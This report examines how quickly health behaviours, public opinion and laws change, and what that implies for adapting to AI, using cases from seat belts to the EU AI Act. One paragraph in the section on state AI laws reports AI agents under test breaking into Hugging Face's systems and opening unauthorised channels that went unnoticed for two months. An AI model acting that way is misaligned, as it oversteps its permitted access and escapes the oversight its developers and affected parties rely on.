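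New parents heard the advice to put babies to sleep on their backs from a nurse or doctor within days of the birth, before they had settled into a routine. The odds of placing a baby on its stomach were about a quarter as high among caregivers whose doctor told them to use the back and avoid the stomach. Experience slowed the change, since mothers who already had a child were more likely to put the new baby on its stomach. But each year brought a new group of parents, so the campaign could succeed without changing many established habits.

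Doctors took decades to start advising parents not to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) pooled the early studies and found that those available by 1970 already linked stomach sleeping to about three times the odds of SIDS. Childcare books kept recommending stomach sleeping until 1988. The review estimates that acting on the 1970 evidence might have saved more than 10,000 babies in Britain and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. The evidence was less clear at the time, because nobody had pooled the studies, and even the pooled estimate ranged from slightly above no effect to more than seven times the odds. Still, American paediatricians took 22 years to change their advice, and parents then made most of the change within four years.

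The gains have since stalled. Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* that caregivers put 12% of four-month-olds and 23% of one-year-olds to bed on their sides or stomachs, with no overall improvement between 2016 and 2022. In the Netherlands, the share of babies sleeping on their backs fell from 92% in 2010–11 to 83% in 2017, according to *Renewed Attention Needed for Prevention of Sudden Unexpected Death in Infancy*. A campaign that relies on reaching people at the right moment has to be repeated for each year's new parents.

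### Salt and sugar in poorer countries

Too little iodine in the diet can damage a child's brain before birth, and adding iodine to salt prevents this for a few cents per person a year. UNICEF estimates that fewer than 20% of households in developing countries used iodised salt in 1990, and about 70% did by 2000. Taking 20% as the starting point, the 10–90 time is about 20 years. Salt producers added the iodine, often because a government required it, so most of these households kept buying salt and cooking as before.

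Oral rehydration required much more of people. A drink of water, sugar and salt can save a child with severe diarrhoea, but a parent has to know the recipe and trust it. In the 1980s the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC sent women from door to door to teach it, and paid them according to how much the mothers remembered. They reached more than 12 million households in about ten years. Personal contact does not always work, since repeated home visits had failed to get most families in Los Molinas to boil their water. But the Bangladeshi mothers had to use the remedy only when a child was ill, and they could see it work.

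### What a campaign achieves by itself

These cases are all famous, and researchers who pool results from ordinary campaigns find much smaller effects. A 2004 meta-analysis led by Leslie Snyder found that American media campaigns changed the behaviour of about 8% of the population on average, as summarised in The Communication Initiative's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns*.

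| Type of campaign | Average change in the share behaving as intended |
|---|---|
| With an enforcement message, such as fines for not wearing a belt | 17 points |
| Adopting a new behaviour, without enforcement | 5 points |
| Preventing a harmful behaviour from starting | 3 points |
| Stopping an existing behaviour, without enforcement | 3 points |

Police were often handing out fines at the same time, so the 17 points can't be attributed to the message alone. *U.S. health campaign effectiveness* (Snyder and Hamilton, 2000), an earlier analysis of 48 campaigns, found a similar overall effect, with a correlation of 0.09 between a campaign and behaviour, or roughly nine extra people in every hundred. A later review included only studies that measured behaviour before and after a campaign and compared it with a control group, and it found an average correlation of 0.05. Five points is probably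 a fair expectation for a campaign with no law behind it. At that rate, raising a behaviour from 10% to 90% of people would take 16 campaigns, even if none of the gains faded.

Offering free or cheaper products helps campaigns change behaviour. The Community Guide's *New Publications Show Health Communication Works* reports a median gain of 8.4 points in trials that combined such offers with publicity. Gains ranged from 4 points for condoms to 10 for products that help people stop smoking.

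More advertising also has more effect, at least on intentions. The CDC's Tips From Former Smokers campaign shows people living with diseases that smoking caused. *Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation* cites an estimate that showing the ads to the average person ten times in three months raised the share of smokers trying to quit by 4.3 percentage points. Most attempts to quit fail, so the share who stopped for good rose by much less.

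Estimates of how long a campaign's effects last vary widely. *Effectiveness of 'Mois sans tabac 2016'*, a study of a French campaign that urged smokers to stop for a month, notes that the effects of media campaigns fade within two or three months. When South Australia suspended its anti-smoking advertising for a year in 2013, smoking stopped falling, and it began to fall again after the advertising returned. The effects of Florida's "truth" campaign, aimed at teenagers, lasted longer. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* found that youth smoking kept falling for three years after the campaign ended and rose only once the teenagers who had seen it had grown up.

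The US government eliminated CDC's Office on Smoking and Health in 2025, and adult smoking still fell that year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Rate Falls to Historic Low* (2026). The effect of the cut is hard to judge so soon. If the damage takes as long to appear as it did in Florida, it might not show until the late 2020s.

### Why some changes were faster

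| Change | Shares and dates | 10–90 time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| British drivers wearing belts | 53% to 93%, January to February 1983 | Under 2 months | National law |
| American babies kept off their stomachs | 30% to 76%, 1992 to 1996 | 8.8 years | Advice from doctors and nurses |
| Households using iodised salt, developing countries | About 20% to 70%, 1990 to 2000 | About 20 years | Salt producers and governments |
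| Americans in front seats wearing belts | 14% to 90%, 1983 to 2016 | 36 years | State laws |
| American adults not smoking | 58% to 90%, 1965 to 2024 | 136 years | Taxes, bans, campaigns and changing norms |

An easy act can fail to spread for a decade even when it might save someone's life, as happened with seat belts. The advice to parents of newborns was also easy to follow, but they were facing a new decision, were worried about their baby and heard the advice from somebody they trusted. Drivers had already made thousands of trips safely without a belt. A law made up for this by giving them an immediate reason to buckle up. Smokers had to overcome an addiction and an organised opponent, and the measures against smoking came gradually over half a century.

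These explanations fit the cases well, but five well-known changes cannot show how much each condition contributes. The fast cases also leave out earlier delays, which had different causes. Doctors could have started the change in sleeping position many years earlier, and Parliament could have done the same for seat belts by voting differently.

### Training people to resist AI-enabled fraud

People can protect themselves against voice-clone scams by hanging up on a panicked call that seems to come from a relative and ringing back on a number they already have. This is free, takes a minute and involves no addiction, so it looks more like wearing a seat belt than giving up smoking. But wearing a seat belt becomes automatic because people do it every time they drive, and most people will rarely or never get a call from a voice clone. Anyone who does get one has to remember the advice years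 later, when they are frightened and the caller is telling them not to hang up.

Anti-fraud campaigns also face opponents who can read the official advice and change their script, whereas the danger of babies sleeping on their stomachs did not change in response to Back to Sleep. The closest comparison is the tobacco industry, but it had to protect its public image, and fraud gangs do not. Police also cannot enforce the advice by fining people who believe a fraudulent caller. Of the conditions that helped earlier campaigns, the easiest to reproduce is a trusted messenger at the right moment, such as a bank clerk who asks about an unusual transfer before sending it.

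Trials of training have mostly found small effects. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence here, because it reports a large randomised experiment on staff at work, and its results are also the most discouraging. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Employees assigned to receive training after falling for one were only 1.7 percentage points less likely than untrained colleagues to fall for later ones. Most people closed the training page almost at once. Those who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

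Teaching people to recognise fake voices looks no better. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to real and machine-made speech and correctly identified the fakes 73% of the time. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly. Voice cloning has improved since, so training that depends on hearing the difference will probably keep losing value. Phoning back doesn't require people to hear the difference, but neither trial tested whether they can learn to do it under pressure.

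Checking sources is harder to turn into a single act, because people would have to do it many times a day and would seldom find out when they had been wrong. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about manipulative techniques. Within a day, viewers were about 5% better than other users at recognising the techniques. Showing such videos to millions of people is cheap, but the study measured recognition rather than what viewers later believed or shared. Research on vaping has the same weakness. *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes* found that messages made young people see vaping as moderately riskier, which does not show that fewer of them vaped.

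If a tenth of people already phoned back to check a request for money before paying, nine in ten would do so by autumn 2035 if the habit spread as fast as the change in babies' sleeping position, and by about 2062 if it spread as fast as seat belt use in the United States. The first date would be in time for AGI in 2050 but far too late for voice cloning, which criminals can already use. Iodised salt may be a better model for this threat, because it protects people without requiring them to change their habits. Similarly, a bank that delays suspicious transfers protects customers who have never heard of voice cloning. In the United States, several thousand banks and credit unions would have to change, instead of a few hundred million people.

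## How quickly do opinions and social norms change?

The share of Americans who hold a given opinion typically changes by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. By comparison, the share who smoke fell by about half a point a year between 1965 and 2024. A plan that needs voters to demand strict rules on AI, or employees to accept new norms at work, therefore depends on a kind of change that usually takes decades. Some opinions change faster, and opinion about AI may be one of them.

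### The usual pace

*Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) measured how fast 483 attitudes changed in the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults since 1972. Rosenfeld used every attitude question the survey asked at least three times over at least ten years, and fitted a straight line to the share of people who gave a particular answer. The median attitude moved by 0.24 percentage points a year, and 95% of attitudes moved by less than 0.97 points a year. At the median rate, an opinion would shift by about a quarter of a point before the end of 2027 and by six points before 2050.

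Views on abortion have changed slowly, which is typical of public opinion. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion, compared with 43.9% in 2016.

Support for same-sex marriage rose more than support for anything else in the survey, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. Its log-odds rose from −2.03 to 0.37, or 0.086 a year. At that rate, support takes about 51 years to go from 10% to 90%, which is longer than Americans took to adopt seat belts. A view that 30% of voters hold today would reach 60% in about 2041. That is before 2050, when the median expert expects AGI, but 14 years after the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher.

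Opinion can move much faster than these figures suggest. Rosenfeld warns that he measured sustained change in one direction, so a swing that later reverses mostly disappears from his results. In his example, the share of Americans who told Gallup that civil rights or race was the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% during 1963, the year of the March on Washington, and was back below 20% by 1965.

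The ten-year minimum also removed some questions about passing events. On one of these, the share of Americans who thought the country should have stayed out of the fighting in Vietnam rose from 22.5% in 1964 to 56.9% in 1972, or 4.3 points a year. But the war changed during those years, so people were not judging the same thing at the end as at the beginning. This also applies to surveys about AI, because AI is changing too.

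### Changed minds and new generations

The average opinion in a country can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in a given period. For example, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries in 1972, and about a quarter did in 2019. Yet views within each cohort were almost the same as in 1972, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* (2019). Cohort replacement contributed more to the change in opinion than changed minds did on six of the eight questions the magazine examined, all except same-sex marriage and marijuana.

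To separate the two effects, researchers can fit an equation that predicts people's answers from the year they were born and the year of the survey. They then calculate:

Change from replacement = (effect of being born one year later) × (rise in the average birth year)

Change within cohorts = (effect of one more calendar year) × (years between the surveys)

Suppose approval of something is 0.4 percentage points higher for each later birth year, and rises by one point a year within every cohort. Over a decade, the average birth year of adults might advance by only nine years because the population is ageing. The replacement of older cohorts by younger ones then adds 3.6 points to overall approval, and people changing their minds adds ten. This method can't show whether people changed their minds because of events or because they got older.

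The share of Americans who say that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018, according to *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021).

| Period | From cohort replacement | From change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +4.8 points (0.3 a year) | −4.6 points (−0.3 a year) |
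| 1991–2002 | +4.9 points (0.4 a year) | +9.6 points (0.9 a year) |
| 2002–2018 | +8.2 points (0.5 a year) | +21.0 points (1.3 a year) |

Until 1991, each generation was more accepting than the one before, but people became less accepting as the years passed, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Opinion changed quickly only once people of all ages began changing their minds in the same direction. Although this issue divided the generations sharply, generational replacement never added more than about half a point a year. A plan that waits for a more AI-literate generation to take over has almost no chance of finishing by the early 2030s.

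Rosenfeld found that American attitudes toward gay sex changed suddenly. The share of Americans who called it "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993, and attitudes shifted in every generation at the same time. This coincided with Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign, in which a major party's nominee openly embraced gay people for the first time. More people were also discovering that they knew someone gay. The share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67% in 2008. In Rosenfeld's model, having such a friend raises a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage from 35% to 53%.

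The timing suggests that Clinton or personal contact may have caused the change, but doesn't prove it. If contact did help, it worked slowly, because support for same-sex marriage passed 50% about 17 years after the share of people with a gay friend did. The change can also reverse. Downey finds in *Sexual morality* that opposition to same-sex relations has risen slightly since 2020.

People may be less willing to change their minds about subjects they find hard to discuss. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, tested this with 56 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They had about 800 people rate how hard each question would be for others in their country to discuss, and suicide, abortion and euthanasia were rated especially hard. Opinions on these sensitive subjects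 changed about as much as opinions on others, but differences between birth cohorts accounted for more of the change. The effect was modest, and the eight countries did not include China, India or any Muslim-majority country.

Their results on homosexuality seem to contradict Kranjac and Wagmiller's. In the United States, a model that uses only people's birth cohort explains about two-thirds as much of the variation in their answers as one that also lets each cohort change over time. But that two-thirds includes lasting disagreements between old and young, which would exist even if average opinion never moved, so it does not show that cohort replacement caused two-thirds of the change.

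### Tipping points

Some norms survive mainly because everyone expects everyone else to follow them. If nobody at a company phones the boss to check a payment request, the first employee to do so looks rude or foolish, but once most people do it, an employee who doesn't looks careless. Either norm can last for years, but even a small push can move a group from one to the other if it changes what people expect.

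*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how large a minority must be to change an established convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners a picture of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. Partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, whatever their partners typed.

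In five groups, the confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other members switched, in some cases all of them. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed the outcome.

A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why the threshold is so sharp. Suppose each person remembers their last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the group are confederates and everyone else uses the old name, the chance that at least seven of someone's last 12 partners used the new name is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% are confederates, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, so others become more likely to switch. In the full model, the tipping point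 for a large population is 24.3%.

Centola and colleagues explicitly say they do not expect the 25% threshold to be universal, though campaigners often quote it as if it applied to whole countries. Other researchers have proposed thresholds from 10% to 40%. Ten small groups are also too few to locate the threshold precisely, since the largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%.

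The larger problem is that countries differ from these groups. In the experiment, any member could meet any other, so everyone regularly met the confederates. In a country, people with unusual views tend to know one another, and many of their opponents never meet them. Nobody in the experiment cared which name won, whereas established norms usually have defenders. In the early 1990s, for example, groups opposed to gay rights had more than ten times the revenue of the leading gay rights groups. Most importantly, the players earned money by agreeing with their partners, while a voter gains little by sharing a stranger's view of AI regulation.

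Opinion polls show no sign of a general tipping point at a quarter of the population. In 2008, 39% of Americans supported same-sex marriage, yet its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. Each side of the abortion debate has had the support of far more than a quarter of the public for half a century without winning over the rest. Most people who hold these views are not as committed as the confederates were, since agreeing with a view is much easier than acting on it at every opportunity.

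Workplaces are a better match because they are small, people deal with the same colleagues repeatedly, and employees benefit from following the same procedure. A manager who wants staff to phone back to check a request before sending money might succeed by getting a quarter of one department to do it every time. The same few people spread across a large company would probably have no effect.

### How foot-binding ended

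Chinese foot-binding is the best-known real case of a norm that tipped. According to *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996), parents bound their daughters' feet because men's families expected it of a bride. A family that stopped on its own risked leaving its daughter unmarried, even if every other family privately wanted to stop. Yet after lasting for centuries, the practice ended within a generation.

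Mackie credits the end of footbinding to a public education campaign, criticism from abroad and associations of parents who made a pledge. Members promised both to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to keep their sons from marrying women with bound feet. The custom had lasted because parents feared that a daughter with unbound feet would not find a husband, and the second promise gave her families to marry into. If 20 of the 100 families in a village signed, each of their daughters could look for a husband among the other 19. A pledge can therefore work with much less than a quarter of the population, as long as the families who sign can intermarry. The confederates in the experiment could not choose to interact with one another in this way, because the researchers assigned their partners at random.

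Mackie proposed using the same method against female genital cutting, which also persists because families consider it necessary for marriage. Attempts to end it had stalled in much of Africa. In 1998, Mackie learned that villagers in Malicounda, Senegal, had come up with their own pledge and that nearby villages were following. This is encouraging evidence for his theory, because the villagers had never heard of it. But UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10* describes the programme behind such pledges, run by the organisation Tostan, as effective but labour-intensive and expensive. A norm may change quickly in one village while reformers take decades to reach all the others.

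Pledges could help with some adaptations to AI. Parents who worry that their child will be the only one in the class without an AI companion face a problem much like the one parents faced with foot-binding, and an agreement among the parents of one class might solve it within weeks. Pledges do little to get hospitals to install backup systems, because each hospital can install them whether or not others do.

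### Opinion about AI

Worry about AI has grown much faster than opinions usually change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. That is three points a year, about 12 times the median rate in Rosenfeld's data and faster than the 1.7 points a year by which support for same-sex marriage grew.

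| Opinion (United States) | Earlier share | Latest share | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, all adults | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) | 3.0 points |
| The same, adults under 30 | 31% (2021) | 55% (2026) | 4.8 points |
| The same, adults aged 65 and over | 43% (2021) | 59% (2026) | 3.2 points |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (2026) | 3.5 points |
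| Workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) | 7 points |

The last row comes from Gallup's polling of workers, described in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). The row covers only one year, so some of the increase could be noise.

Concern rose because people of every age changed their minds, not because younger cohorts replaced older ones. Young adults were the least concerned group in 2021, so cohort replacement alone would have slightly lowered the average.

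But concern about AI jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The average change from 2023 to 2026 was zero, even though AI improved enormously. The main exception is adults under 30, whose concern has kept rising. A single jump followed by a plateau looks more like a reaction to news than like the long rise in support for same-sex marriage, so it would be a mistake to project a rise of three points a year into the future.

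The comparison with Rosenfeld's rates is also somewhat unfair because his questions ran for 25 years on average, long enough for fast and slow periods to even out. Over one two-year period, attitudes to gay sex moved by more than five points a year. AI is a newer subject than abortion or religion, and many people had probably not thought much about it in 2021. This is a reason to expect that opinion about AI can move quickly again, in either direction.

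Support for regulating AI is already very high. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI, and that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, with 9% opposed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

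The share of Americans who want AI to slow down depends on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted companies to slow down. In the October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than half said that slowing AI would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Differences in wording can therefore affect results as much as five years of change in opinion. In all three polls, though, most people said AI was developing too fast or should slow down, so most Americans would need little persuading that AI needs rules.

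### From agreement to votes

People can agree that AI needs rules without giving anything up. In the October poll, most people also called economic growth highly important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Rules might slow both, but respondents did not have to choose between rules and these other goals.

Americans put AI much lower when they have to rank it against other issues. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, survey respondents ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including AI, health care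 and immigration.

Even voters who care most about AI may find it hard to express that concern by voting. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Voters can act more easily on local questions, for example by going to a planning meeting to oppose an AI data centre. In a separate poll reported by EconoTimes, 72% of people opposed having one in their community.

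Concern has not kept people from using AI either. In February 2026, 24% of American adults used chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. People can use AI and still worry about it, just as drivers can support speed limits, so rising concern does not show that people are protecting themselves.

Plans that rely on public pressure therefore depend on AI becoming more important to voters who already agree with them. The civil rights figures suggest this can happen within a year, and an AI disaster might have a similar effect. But the increased attention may not last, since attention to civil rights fell by more than half in two years. Politicians who wait for a disaster before drafting a law could spend much of that time writing it.

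## How long do laws and public institutions take to respond?

Between 1981 and 2010, the US workplace safety regulator took almost eight years on average to write a new rule. Laws on some well-known hazards took far longer, in one case a century. Recent AI laws have moved faster, partly because they require less of companies, but the European Union has postponed its most demanding rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher sometime in 2027.

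### From first warning to compliance

A legal response has five stages: somebody suspects a harm, the authorities accept the evidence, lawmakers pass a law, the law comes into force, and people comply with it. The table gives dates for these stages for three hazards.

| Stage | Asbestos (Britain) | Car design (United States) | CFCs (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm suspected | 1898 | 1942 | 1974 |
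| Evidence accepted | 1930 for lung scarring, 1960s for cancer | Mid-1950s | 1976 to 1988 |
| Law passed | 1931 for dust control, 1999 for a full ban | 1966 | 1987 |
| Law in force | 1932 and 1999 | 1968 | 1989 |
| Compliance | Old asbestos is still in many buildings | Late 1970s for most cars on the road | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere |

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A government inquiry confirmed in 1930 that the dust scarred workers' lungs, and from 1932 some factories had to control it. Doctors linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Each finding renewed the argument over how much asbestos was safe. In 1998, Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last type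 in legal use.

The United States took even longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban asbestos in 1989, but a court threw out most of the ban two years later, and Congress did not restore the agency's powers until 2016. For much of that time, industry groups attacked researchers and argued that only some forms of the mineral were dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* The ban came in 2024, 126 years after Deane's warning, and gives some factories up to 12 years to comply.

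In 1942, the American researcher Hugh De Haven began making the new argument that passengers often died because of what they hit inside the car, so a better-designed car could make the same crash survivable. Cornell University's studies of real crashes supported this in the 1950s. Congress did little before Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a bestseller about the car industry's neglect of safety, in November 1965. Congress passed a safety law ten months later, and most of the first standards for new cars took effect in January 1968.

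Those standards didn't apply to cars already on the road, so the protection spread only as people replaced them. Most Americans didn't wear seat belts until long after manufacturers had to fit them. The government first proposed requiring airbags in 1969, but they became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models, after years of lawsuits and reversals by successive administrations.

### Why the ozone treaty came sooner

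CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol.

CFCs were easier to regulate because a few chemical companies made nearly all of them. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, so governments had few opponents to win over and few factories to watch. Substitutes were also within reach. Spray cans could use other gases immediately, and the United States had banned CFCs from most of them in 1978. Replacements for refrigerators were not ready, but DuPont said in 1986 that it could have some in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty created that market, which helped to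 produce the substitutes that made compliance affordable.

The third condition was a trade penalty. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and restrictions on products containing CFCs followed. Each country that joined made staying out more expensive for the rest, much as each family that signed a pledge against foot-binding made it easier for the next to sign. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to switch and, from 1990, money to help them do it.

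British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, just before the strongest evidence that CFCs caused the hole came out. Because the science was not yet settled, the original treaty required only a 50% cut in CFCs by 1999. It also let members tighten the timetable by majority vote, without each country having to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to end production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

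Even the famously successful phase-out of CFCs took 22 years from the first warning to the end of legal production in rich countries, apart from a few exempt uses, and 36 years in poorer ones. Emissions of one CFC rose again after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China.

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, just as only a few made CFCs. But unlike CFC makers, a company asked to give up a powerful model has no safer product that does the same job. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them at almost no cost, whereas making CFCs requires a factory.

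### How long a typical rule takes

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) is a better guide to how long regulation usually takes than three famous hazards. In it, Congress's auditors timed all 58 significant rules that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed between 1981 and 2010. The rules took 93 months on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. More than half of that time usually passed before OSHA published a proposal, and the remaining steps took 39 months on average.

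The figures leave out several kinds of delay. The auditors measured from when OSHA publicly began work on a rule, so they did not count years when a hazard was known but the agency was busy with something else. They also counted only finished rules, so they left out those still in progress. OSHA had been working on rules for silica dust since 1997, beryllium since 2000 and slippery or unsafe walking surfaces since 2003, and it completed all three in 2016 or early 2017. Adding them would raise the average only to about 98 months. Hazards for which OSHA never started a rule would matter more, but they have no completion time to average.

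OSHA is also slower than most agencies. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it takes 50% longer than the EPA to issue a rule, and that a quarter of its rules took ten years or more. But its early rules, including a controversial one on asbestos, took six months to two years, according to testimony published by the Senate HELP Committee. Officials and experts told GAO that more procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict review by the courts had lengthened the process.

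Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 rules, and these took 55 months on average, compared with an implied average of about 100 months for the other 49. Deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because Congress may set them for rules that already have strong support, and it exempted at least three of the nine from certain procedures, such as inviting public comment. Even at the faster pace, a rule begun today would not be ready until mid-2031.

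### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Red tape and lobbying explain much of this delay, but even without them lawmakers would face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. By the 1960s, for example, whole suburbs had been built around cars.

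The "pacing problem" is the widening gap between a technology that changes quickly and the laws meant to govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues popularized the term in a 2011 book. Lawmakers who take four years to write rules can still write sensible ones for a technology that doubles in ability every four years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double about 13 times in four years, a roughly 10,000-fold increase. Nobody can confidently extend the trend that far, but even a small fraction of that growth would leave lawmakers regulating a very different technology from the one they studied.

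Collingridge's dilemma calls for a different remedy from the pacing problem because it concerns a lack of knowledge rather than speed. Faster procedures would narrow the gap in speed between law and technology, but they could also commit a country sooner to a rule based on a poor guess.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text appeared three years and three months later, in July 2024. The Act came into force that August, but its duties start in stages. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the main dates.

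| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as manipulative AI | February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as in hiring or education | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as lifts or toys | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

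The Act should therefore take full effect seven years and three months after the proposal, which is close to OSHA's average for a single rule. This is fairly quick for a law covering 27 countries and most of the economy, but AI changes a lot in seven years. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. The Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations.

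Late technical standards caused much of the postponement. These standards turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Without them, companies could not easily comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026.

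The EU changed the dates far faster than it had written the law. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 as part of a "Digital Omnibus", according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley notes that they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for high-risk uses. The same law bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the bill. Europe can evidently act within a year when a change is narrow and few people oppose it, though postponing duties is also easier than imposing them.

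### State laws in America

American states have moved faster than Europe, as the dates reported by The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster show.

| State law | Signed | In force | First compulsory independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 2028 |

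California's law took about a year to go from introduction to taking effect, and New York's will have taken 22 months. California's governor had vetoed an earlier, more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and the state's process took 23 months if counted from that bill's introduction. Illinois lawmakers had passed SB 315 by early June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a federal draft.

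The laws could take effect quickly because they apply to a handful of companies and mostly require them to publish safety plans, which large developers were already doing, and to report serious incidents. A legislature can require such disclosures within months, but checking whether they are true takes longer, and the first law to require independent audits does not require them until 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right that an AI able to replace human researchers will arrive in 2027, it will arrive before the first compulsory audit.

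Reporting rules, such as California's requirement that developers report a critical incident within 15 days, also depend on the company noticing that something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the agents had opened unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI did not detect them until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

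### Where federal law stands

The United States has no general federal law on advanced AI. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. That month, officials used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

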